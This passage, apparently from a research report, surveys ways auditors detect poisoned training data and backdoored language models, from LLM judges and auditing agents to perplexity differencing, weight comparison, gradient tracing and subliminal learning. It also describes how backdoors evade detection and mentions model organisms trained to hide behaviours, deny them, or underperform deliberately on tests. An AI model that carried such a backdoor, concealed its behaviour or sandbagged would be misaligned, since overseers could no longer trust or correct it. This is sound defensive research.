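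How much a flag means depends on how rare the poison is. The relation is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged example is poisoned = (poisoned examples ÷ clean examples) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate).

In the sample of 10,000 examples, 100 are poisoned and share the sentence-structure trigger. The reference filter flags all 100, along with about 1,455 (14.7%) of the 9,900 clean examples. Only 6.4% of the flagged examples are therefore poisoned, compared with 1% of the whole sample.

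Poisoned examples can be far rarer in pretraining data. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a screen that catches them all with a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 100,000 clean ones, so only about 0.25% of the flagged documents are poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be 0.00025%.

Whether this matters depends on what the auditor does with the flags:

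- **Deleting every flagged document** costs 0.1% of the corpus, which a developer would hardly notice. Deleting 15% of a carefully written fine-tuning set is more expensive.
- **Having a person check each flag** would take about 1,670 hours at one minute per document, to find 250 poisoned ones.
- **Counting the flags** would not reveal whether an attack had taken place. If false alarms occur independently, their total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 316, which is more than the 250 flags that the poison adds.

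RFTC's clustering stage solves the problem in the small example, where it reduced the false positive rate to 0.0%. However, that figure is rounded, so a true rate of 0.04% would also appear as 0.0%. That rate would produce 40,000 false alarms in a corpus of 100 million documents. A test on 10,000 examples can't measure the much lower rate that such a corpus requires.

### Open-ended answers and language models as judges

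Overlap works when the prompt leaves little choice about what to say. Two good translations of a sentence about a ferry usually share some word pairs, as do two correct answers to a factual question. But "Morning Crumb" and "The Rolling Pin" are both good names for a bakery, and they share no words. The reference filter would flag most examples like this and pass nearly the whole dataset on to the clustering stage, which does badly on its own when poison is rare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers is still difficult.

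A large language model can instead read each example and judge whether it looks planted. It doesn't need the stored response to match its own answer, so if a prompt asks for a bakery name, it can accept any sensible one.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, measured how well this works with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini. The model first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched one. On a standard backdoor dataset with the trigger string "BadMagick", it flagged 100% of the poisoned examples and 6.0% of the others. Some of those false alarms are excusable because the examples contained harmful responses even without the trigger.

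The judge flagged 7.8% of clean examples, which would be about 4,000 in a clean instruction set of 52,000. It also depends on suspicious wording. When poisoned examples contained none, the judge flagged at most 5.8% of them, even with a full description of the attack, so it flagged them no more often than clean examples.

Anthropic already uses judges of this kind to screen data, as one of several defences, according to *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that data that passes screening can still make a small model misbehave. A judge can also carry a backdoor from its own training data, as *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated.

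A judge that reads one example at a time can miss an attack that is visible only in the dataset as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore had a language model assess complete fine-tuning jobs. Their auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could look up examples in the dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run tests and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks that get past ordinary content filters and on five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times.

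The auditor detected 23.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1% when it had access only to the dataset, and 56.2% when it had all its tools. One attack hid harmful examples in a dataset that was 99% harmless. An auditor that opened a few examples at random usually missed them, but it succeeded when other copies of the model first summarized every part of the dataset.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The five harmless jobs provided only 100 audits, so a 1% false positive rate allows a single mistake, and the highest-scoring harmless audits determine the threshold. When Egler and colleagues removed only the code-writing tool, detection fell from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but barely changed at a 5% false positive rate, from 60.1% to 59.5%. The auditor was therefore about equally good at recognizing attacks with and without the tool, and a few high scores for harmless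 jobs account for most of the drop at the 1% rate.

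## Can comparing two trained models expose behaviour planted by the data?

An auditor may receive a finished model without its training corpus, and even a screened corpus may still contain poison. In either case, the auditor can look for planted behaviour in the model itself. This doesn't always require guessing the trigger, because many backdoored models occasionally produce their planted text without it. Perplexity differencing, a 2026 method, exploits these leaks. The auditor collects thousands of short texts from the target model and uses a reference model to pick out the strangest.

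### How perplexity differencing works

The auditor needs both models and their token probabilities, but neither the training data nor the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from ordinary text, such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the target model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A chat model can instead receive the message "Tell me anything", with the opening as the first words of its reply.
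3. Calculate the perplexity of each completion under the target model and under the reference model.
4. Subtract the target model's perplexity from the reference model's, sort the completions by the result and read the top 10 or 100.

Suppose one completion drifts into the lighthouse sentence and another describes the weather. The lighthouse text might have a perplexity of 1.3 under the target model and 60 under the reference model, a difference of 58.7. The weather text might have perplexities of 1.8 and 4, a difference of 2.2, which puts it far down the list. (These figures are invented.)

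The target model always chooses its most probable token, so nearly all its completions have low perplexity under that model, and the ranking depends mainly on how badly the reference model predicts them. Unlike CleanGen's token ratio, the method needs only one number per completion from each model, so the two models can divide text into tokens differently. However, a few planted words in a long, otherwise ordinary completion have little effect on its perplexity.

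### Tests on 76 model organisms

The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms from several model families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Some had backdoors whose output ranged from a fixed sentence to insecure code. Others had learned false facts, or had been fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject and then gave harmful advice on many. For the vast majority, the top completions showed what the fine-tuning had planted.

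When a backdoor's output was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually came first in the list of completions and appeared again further down, even though no prompt contained the trigger. Models fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice produced harmful statements on subjects their fine-tuning data never mentioned, and these were also concentrated near the top of the list.

The published counts use whichever source of openings worked best for each model. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't pick the best source in advance and would have to read several lists.

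The method failed on a few models. Some had learned to underperform deliberately on tests, but none of their top completions showed it. For one of these models, the completions instead showed a habit of using double negatives, which its creators had added as a distraction. Another model assumed its user was a woman, but its top 100 completions contained no clear sign of this. Such behaviour is hard to find this way because each completion can look ordinary by itself. Deliberate underperformance is also unlikely to appear unless the model is answering a test.

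### The AuditBench comparison

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 model organisms for comparing auditing tools. They made each one by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The team then used two methods to train the models not to admit to their behaviour.

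An AI agent questions each model and submits ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows their three best tools and the later result for perplexity differencing.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
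|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Replies that the model had to continue from chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Top completions from perplexity differencing | 73% |

Detection depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Plain-text continuations exposed more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Perplexity differencing scored nearly perfectly on the document-trained models but averaged 73% overall, which implies that it succeeded only about half the time on the others.

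### An unrelated reference model

The obvious reference is a checkpoint of the target model, a copy of its weights saved before fine-tuning, because the two models then differ only as a result of the fine-tuning. An outside auditor may not be able to get that checkpoint, so the developers repeated the AuditBench test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, as the reference. OLMo is from a different model family than Llama and has a tenth as many parameters.

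OLMo worked nearly as well. The agent still did better than with any of the earlier tools, and its success rate improved on mostly the same models. This may be because the ranking requires a reference model that predicts ordinary text well and the planted text badly, and any competent model that has not learned the planted behaviour should do both.

This result matters most for poison in pretraining data. A checkpoint saved after pretraining has already learned from that poison, so the planted text would rank near the bottom. An unrelated model avoids the problem if its corpus was free of the poison. AuditBench doesn't show what happens if that corpus was poisoned too, because its behaviours came from fine-tuning data that OLMo had never trained on.

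### How well model organisms represent poisoned pretraining

All 76 model organisms learned their behaviour through fine-tuning, often on data with a single theme. In AuditBench, half of the 6,000 conversations used to teach a behaviour demonstrated it. By contrast, the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny fraction of their largest model's training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make their models unusually easy to audit.

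Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how far the effects of such training spread. They compared the activations of 33 model organisms, the numbers each model computes internally as it reads, before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read random web text, and the comparison used the first five tokens. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general subject or purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

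The traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

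Even in the most diluted of these mixtures, a third of the documents concerned the planted facts, a far larger share than in a poisoned pretraining corpus. A backdoor from pretraining might therefore leak much less often. If it leaks in a fraction *p* of completions, the chance of seeing at least one leak in 10,000 completions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000.

An auditor who samples 10,000 completions has a 95% chance of seeing the planted text if the backdoor leaks once in about 3,300 completions, but only a 1% chance if it leaks once in a million. In the second case, the auditor would need about three million completions for a 95% chance. Nobody has measured the leak rate *p* for a model with a few hundred poisoned documents in its pretraining data, so we can't assume that the success rate on model organisms applies to such a model.

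The developers also conclude from their results that a model organism is a poor test of methods for finding truly hidden behaviour if it reveals its secret in response to random prompts.

### Measuring distance from clean models

A ranked list of differences between two models always has a top entry, even when both models are clean. To judge whether a difference is suspicious, the auditor needs to know how much clean models normally differ. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) measured this for image classifiers in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*.

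In one scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and pays a company to train a model on a dataset the authority supplies. The company might secretly add photographs of fruit and label them "horse". The model would recognize horses normally but also classify fruit as horses. This is a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a kind of image instead of a fixed pattern.

The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones by the method it has asked the company to use. The clean models differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. To compare two models, the authority gives them the same images and measures how far their raw scores diverge. The company's model is then rated by its median distance from the clean models, and a rating above a threshold counts as evidence of a backdoor. The authority sets the threshold where it best separates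 its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Random guessing gives a J of 0 on average, and perfect classification gives 1.

Berta and colleagues judged each of the 28 models using the other 27. With ordinary training and ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both main datasets, so 26 of the 28 judgements were right. J rose to 1.00 on both when they trained the models to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the images. They calculated that the true J could still be as low as 0.80 after a perfect score on 28 models. They also chose their distance measure after comparing many alternatives on these same models, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

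A company that knows about the test can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues included such models in a harder test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models. J was only 0.48 with ordinary test images, even though the authority now had 180 models of its own for comparison. J was 0.72 with artificial images designed to activate a class without resembling its normal examples.

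The researchers estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. That may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but it rules out the method for a large language model. The authority must also be sure that its own dataset is free of poison, or its supposedly clean models will share the backdoor.

### Comparing changes in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the target model. The auditor takes a clean model fine-tuned from the same base model and subtracts its weights from the target model's. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation in the early layers. If the target model has learned to react to a particular word, the result for that word should be unusually large.

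These raw values are of little use by themselves. Khilar found that the values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, because both sets mostly reflected the base model. The method therefore uses at least five more clean models to work out the normal range for each token. A token's final score is how many standard deviations its value is above the clean average.

Khilar tested the method on small models with a backdoor that made them agree with a user's wrong answer to questions about capital cities. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. In the main test, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, both with fewer than half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a far higher share than in the pretraining attacks.

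A model's highest token score can also be used to test whether it has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score that held-out clean models produced, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In a further test, two of six clean models also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models, the test flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

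An attacker who controls training can defeat the method by penalizing the weight changes it detects. Khilar tried this with two triggers, and the method recovered neither, while the backdoors still worked every time. Someone who can only plant documents can't do this. The subtraction is a more serious limitation for poisoned pretraining data, because both models inherit what the base model learned, so a backdoor already in the base model largely cancels out.

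### Why a difference is not evidence of poison

The false alarms at a low learning rate came from an innocent difference in training. Berta and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a company saves money by training for fewer rounds than it promised. Its model could be far enough from the clean ones to fail the test without containing a backdoor, although the customer would still have reason to complain about the shortened training.

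Ordinary post-training can produce differences that look even more deliberate. One test of perplexity differencing compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its base version. Many of the top completions concerned Chinese law and regulation or repeated official political language. The comparison exposed a real change in behaviour, but it gave no reason to think an outsider had tampered with the data.

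A difference between two models is therefore a lead that the auditor has to follow back to the training data.

### From behaviour to training examples

If the exposed behaviour is a fixed sentence, the auditor can search the corpus for it. A search for "The lighthouse opens at noon" would find the planted pages, and reading a few of them would show that *velquarine* always comes just before the sentence. This reveals the trigger, which perplexity differencing doesn't. The auditor can then enter the trigger into the model and check whether the sentence follows.

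An exact search fails if the attacker has varied the wording. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents *CodeTracer*, a tool that handles this problem for models that complete code. A language model first describes what is unsafe about a bad completion. A search system then retrieves the training files with the most similar passages, and the language model reads each one to decide whether it does the same unsafe thing. Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in most of their tests, and they report high accuracy across ten kinds of attack. However, because the method looks for similar files, it could also find one written by a programmer who made the same mistake innocently.

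Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Many use gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the model's internal state at the end of a prompt with the change in that state that would make the first word of the response more likely. It calculates this for the bad response and for every training example, then ranks the examples by their similarity to the bad response. In a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, at least 99.9% of the top 100 were poisoned on average. For older gradient methods, the figure was between 2.5% and 9.8%, close to the 5% expected from random selection. The test began with prompts that already contained the trigger, so an auditor would have to find the trigger first.

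The result also depends on what the auditor tries to trace. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on science questions, with a backdoor that produced wrong answers. When they traced the whole response with an older gradient method, 56.8% of the highest-ranked 5% of training examples were poisoned. Tracing only the answer token raised this to 94.7%. Removing the highest-ranked 10% cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, which is much stronger evidence that those examples had caused the behaviour than similarity is.

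A model's behaviour can look nothing like the data that caused it. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could trace such answers back to the code. They compared each model's harmful answers with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. Chance would rank an insecure example above a secure one 50% of the time. The method did so 86.5% of the time for one model, but only 60.4% for another. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors, which is fast enough for large fine-tuning sets.

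Ranking examples one by one can still give an incomplete explanation. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor by making clear which feature of the poisoned examples is the trigger. Removing those clean examples might therefore also weaken the backdoor.

Training examples that cause bad behaviour are poison only if someone added or altered them for that purpose. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a widely used fine-tuning set that their method linked most closely to unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into giving harmful answers. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, and nothing suggests that an attacker put them there. To distinguish an attack from an accident, an auditor would also have to find out where the examples came from, for instance whether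 the *velquarine* pages appeared on unrelated websites in the same week.

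## Can poisoned data look ordinary to every model?

Searching a corpus for planted text works only if the text is related to the behaviour it causes. Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in 2025 where the two are unrelated, which they called subliminal learning. A student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output never mentions the trait.

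### The number-sequence experiment

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation, that tells it to love cats and think about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random-looking numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as the same model without the system prompt and trains on the remaining replies, typically about 10,000. The researchers then ask it to name its favourite animal.

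In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with a teacher model whose answers favored wolves. They asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. It mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, depending on the fine-tuning settings, compared with 8.9% for the original model, which had not trained on the lists.

If an attacker had written the system prompt, each of those lists would be a poisoned example, even though it contained only digits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that misaligned behaviour, and not just a harmless taste for cats, can pass to a student in this way. However, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found in *Subliminal Steering* that a system prompt produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models they tested, and that it failed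 to pass on a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans.

### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose a student and its teacher start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher's output can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input.

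The algebra is short. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use the same approximations in their own analysis. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects each output. A step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

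Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative. A student that imitates the teacher on number lists therefore tends to pick up whatever else changed in the teacher. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs comes from that, and the overlap is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

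The theorem covers a single step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it doesn't cover a teacher that was only given a system prompt. Experiments provide some evidence beyond these limits. Cloud and colleagues got the effect with both fine-tuned and prompted teachers. Li and colleagues took a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and trained a student only to match some spare outputs of this network on random noise. The student became far better than chance at recognizing digits, but only if it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

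Language models show a similar dependence. Draganov and colleagues reported that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reported some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

### What an audit would miss

The number lists would be hard to find with the suspicion score. Suppose a student has learned to predict the lists exactly as its teacher does, and is compared with the original model, the closest possible reference. Hu and colleagues measured an average loss per token on such lists of 0.410 when the model had the teacher's system prompt and 0.516 when it had its default one. The difference of 0.106 corresponds to a typical suspicion score of e^0.106, or about 1.11, whereas CleanGen's threshold is 20.

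Some tokens would score higher than this average. Earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to rare positions where teachers with different biases would continue a list differently. But an auditor who found a high score there would see only a digit, with nothing to connect it to cats. A reference model from another family would make the audit harder, because its predictions about digits would differ from the target model's for many reasons unrelated to poisoning.

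Comparing stored responses with a reference model's answers wouldn't help either. Two random continuations of a list share few pairs of numbers, regardless of which models wrote them, so the comparison would flag clean and poisoned lists alike. A language model that judges examples one at a time would find only valid answers to an ordinary request.

The auditor could instead train a model on the suspect data and test how it behaves. If this trial model comes from a different family than the target, it may not show the trait, and the auditor would wrongly clear the data. Even with the right base model, the auditor could miss the trait, because the effect depends on how the model is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists using different methods. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, but 87% of the time when they used the smallest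 version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong under both methods.

These results correct those of Nief and colleagues, who found no effect when they trained all the weights. They also found that LoRA worked best at intermediate adapter sizes, but they used the same learning rate for every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly.

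Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. In another run of the wolf experiment, they fine-tuned the student, a Qwen model, under a system prompt that described it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one, compared with 8.9% before training. The ChatGPT prompt acted much like a trigger, although nobody had planted it as one. An auditor who tested this student under Qwen's default prompt would have found fewer mentions of wolves than before training.

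Test results also depend on the question asked. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday requests.

### Recovering the trait from the whole dataset

Ten thousand lists together contain more evidence than any one of them. Hu and colleagues showed that, with enough unfiltered data, a teacher's own system prompt predicts its replies at least as well, on average, as any other. An auditor can therefore search for the system prompt that makes the suspect data most probable and then inspect that prompt.

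Their method, SALVE, carries out this search in three steps:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go, and tune them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. In each round, sample 64 possible continuations and keep the four versions that best predict a batch of the data.

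In 20 runs on lists from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt containing the right animal 18 times. Seven other methods of searching for the prompt never found the right animal. One of them had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and propose prompts. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had no effect on a student model in ordinary training, so it can find traits that training a trial model would miss.

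This is a serious objection to the claim that such data is undetectable. But the tests favoured the auditor, because the auditor used the same model that wrote the lists and every list came from the biased teacher. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would change the best-fitting prompt much less.

### Many weak correlations

The number lists are an artificial case, but ordinary data can have hidden effects too. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain both with a property called log-linearity. They start from earlier evidence that a language model's probabilities have a simple approximate structure:

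log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *φ*(*s*).

Here *s* is the system prompt, *p* the user's request and *r* the response. The functions *ψ* and *φ* each turn text into a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers. Adding a system prompt such as "You really love owls" amounts to a shift in one direction, *v* = *φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅), where ∅ is an empty prompt. This changes the log-probability of any response by about *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *v*.

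This change is small for most examples, and it can be positive or negative even if the example has nothing to do with owls. Training on many examples whose changes are slightly positive moves the model in the direction *v*, as if it had received the system prompt. A teacher prompted to love owls produces such examples automatically, because it tends to output the numbers that its prompt makes more likely.

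If this account is right, someone could also find suitable examples in existing data. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference datasets, which pair a better response with a worse one. They calculated how much a system prompt would raise the model's preference for the better response in each pair, then trained models on the highest-scoring pairs. One model learned to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Others began to favour an animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. According to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture about this work, the researchers had removed examples directly related to the target behaviour.

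Nobody wrote or altered any of these examples for an attack. The selection alone caused the behaviour, so an auditor who checked each example and its origin would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to add up the evidence across examples. Suppose, using invented figures, that the changes in log-probability for one behaviour average 0.01 above normal, with a standard deviation of 1 between examples. A single example is then useless as evidence, but across 100,000 independent examples the total is 1,000 above normal, about three times its standard deviation of 316. To calculate this excess, the auditor has to guess which behaviour to test and know what is normal for clean data.

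The effects of the selected data also appeared in models from other families. Aden-Ali and colleagues' account allows for this because it assumes that *ψ* is roughly the same in different models, but it doesn't explain why the effects of the number lists mostly fail to transfer between families. Hu and colleagues observe that transfer is possible when the requests in the data cover a broad range of subjects, which requests for number lists do not. Draganov and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poison transferred between model families and survived all 11 dataset-level defences they tested, although later investigators found subtle traces that people and language models can often recognize.

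### Is poison detectable in principle?

Two theoretical papers appear to give opposite answers to this question. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

They support this with image classifiers. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Each training picture was plausible, since cats in hats do exist, and had the correct label. They also found a backdoor's effect without any attacker or change to the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a standard classifier label it "tennis ball", because of patterns already in its training set.

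Text has similar patterns. A rare drug name always followed by the same legal warning has the same statistical form as *velquarine* followed by the lighthouse sentence.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look different inside the network, and others that the trigger is small or that the poison reduces accuracy on clean data. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that each additional example containing it changes the model's predictions more than an additional example of any other feature. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

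*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if poisoning works, a statistical test can detect it, however much computing power the attacker has. The test compares the labels that two datasets make plausible for the same input.

Suppose an attacker adds a small magenta square to some training images and labels them "airliner". The auditor takes an image of a military jet with such a square and calculates, for each possible label, the share of known clean examples that are at least as unusual as this image would be with that label. Labels whose share exceeds a threshold *ε* form a prediction set. The auditor then builds a second set the same way, using the suspect dataset in place of the clean examples. If a dataset is clean, its set should contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If both datasets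 are clean and independent, the two sets should therefore share a label with probability at least (1 − *ε*)², which is about 90% when *ε* is 0.05.

With an effective attack, the clean data might allow only the label "military jet" for an image, and the poisoned data only "airliner". The two sets of labels don't overlap, so the test flags the image. The proof depends largely on the definition of "effective", which requires the poisoned data to support only the attacker's label and the clean data to rule it out.

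The theorem has several other conditions:

- The clean data must be exchangeable, which means that the order of the examples carries no information.
- The task must have a finite set of labels, so the theorem does not cover a chatbot's free-form replies.
- The attacker must alter existing examples with a trigger. The definition of success doesn't directly cover attacks that add new examples, as someone publishing web pages would.
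- The auditor must have some data that is known to be clean. How much is an open question.

Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on two sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals, it missed 1.2% to 1.4% of poisoned images at the highest poisoning rate and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. At the lowest rate, the trigger still worked on 69% of test images, but the method missed about 48% of poisoned images. An attack that works only some of the time can often escape detection, which is consistent with the theorem's strict definition of an effective attack.

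The two papers are compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues consider an auditor who has a single dataset and doesn't know what clean data looks like. Esfandiari and colleagues give the auditor a clean dataset for comparison, which is the sort of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence needs. A clean copy of the image set, from before anyone added hats, could expose the hats but not the tennis balls, which are in both copies.

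The trace in the theorem is also a difference in predictions, not in how the examples look. Subliminal learning is consistent with this, though the theorem doesn't cover it. The number lists look ordinary, but under the right conditions a student trained on them gives unusual answers to questions about animals.

The theorem's central condition fails when both datasets contain the same poison. If the comparison data contains the same images with magenta squares, its prediction set no longer excludes the label "airliner". The two prediction sets then overlap, and the test passes the image.

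## How does the same poison get into separately trained models?

Two developers can collect their data independently, using different software and filters, and still end up with the same web pages if both start from the same public archive. In that case, models described as "trained on separate data" were trained on different files that contain some of the same pages.

For both models to have the same backdoor, three things must happen:

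1. Both developers use a source that contains the poison.
2. Enough poisoned documents get through each developer's filters.
3. Both models learn the planted behaviour and keep it through post-training.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first of these. Showing that two corpora share a source is much easier than showing that two models learned the same thing from it.

### Sources that developers share

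The most important shared source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a free archive of billions of web pages. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list public corpora that draw on it, including C4, The Pile, OSCAR, RefinedWeb, RedPajama, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. They add that the web data used to train GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM is also based on Common Crawl.

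These corpora differ mainly in how their creators filtered the archive, and even the filters share origins. The DCLM team compared several public corpora and found that RefinedWeb, which comes solely from Common Crawl, produced the best models. They then adopted RefinedWeb's rule-based filters for their own corpus (*DataComp-LM*, 2024).

Wikipedia is another shared source. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google, and 1.5% of The Pile, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers normally download an official snapshot, so two companies can easily have identical copies.

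Code corpora overlap because they draw on the same public repositories. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten large corpora and found many automatically generated files from the Unity game engine in both The Stack, a code corpus, and The Pile. The Pile and RedPajama have the same longest document, an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens. Developers used The Pile to train the Pythia models and RedPajama to reproduce Meta's first Llama.

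Developers also reuse published instruction datasets for fine-tuning. Poisoned examples in a popular dataset would reach every model fine-tuned on it without having to get through a web crawl. Fine-tuning attacks can work with fewer than 100 poisoned examples.

Finally, many developers generate training text with an existing model. If two developers use the same one, a flaw in its output can reach both of their models, although hidden traits like those in the number lists rarely pass between model families.

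### How much the corpora overlap

Separate teams built the Finnish corpora mC4-Fi and CC-Fi from Common Crawl, and many of the same pages ended up in both. According to *FinGPT* (2023), 65% of the web addresses in mC4-Fi were also in CC-Fi. Only 29% of the addresses in CC-Fi were in mC4-Fi, because CC-Fi is more than twice as large. The text from a shared address was similar but not identical. On average, 73% of the five-word sequences in the mC4-Fi version of a page also appeared in the CC-Fi version.

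*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured overlap in several other languages. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, whose creators worked independently, shared 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish text. C4 and CulturaX shared 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, but CulturaX and ArabicWeb24 shared only 0.41 billion. An auditor therefore has to measure overlap for the specific pair of corpora, which requires both developers to make their data available.

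Overlap is much lower for text that the large crawls tend to miss. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages and PDF files. A search of other German datasets found no candidate near-duplicates for 88% of its documents.

Deduplication removes repeated copies within a corpus and normally keeps one, so it doesn't reduce the overlap between corpora. Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates in C4, whereas 49% of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. But even two perfectly deduplicated corpora could have every document in common.

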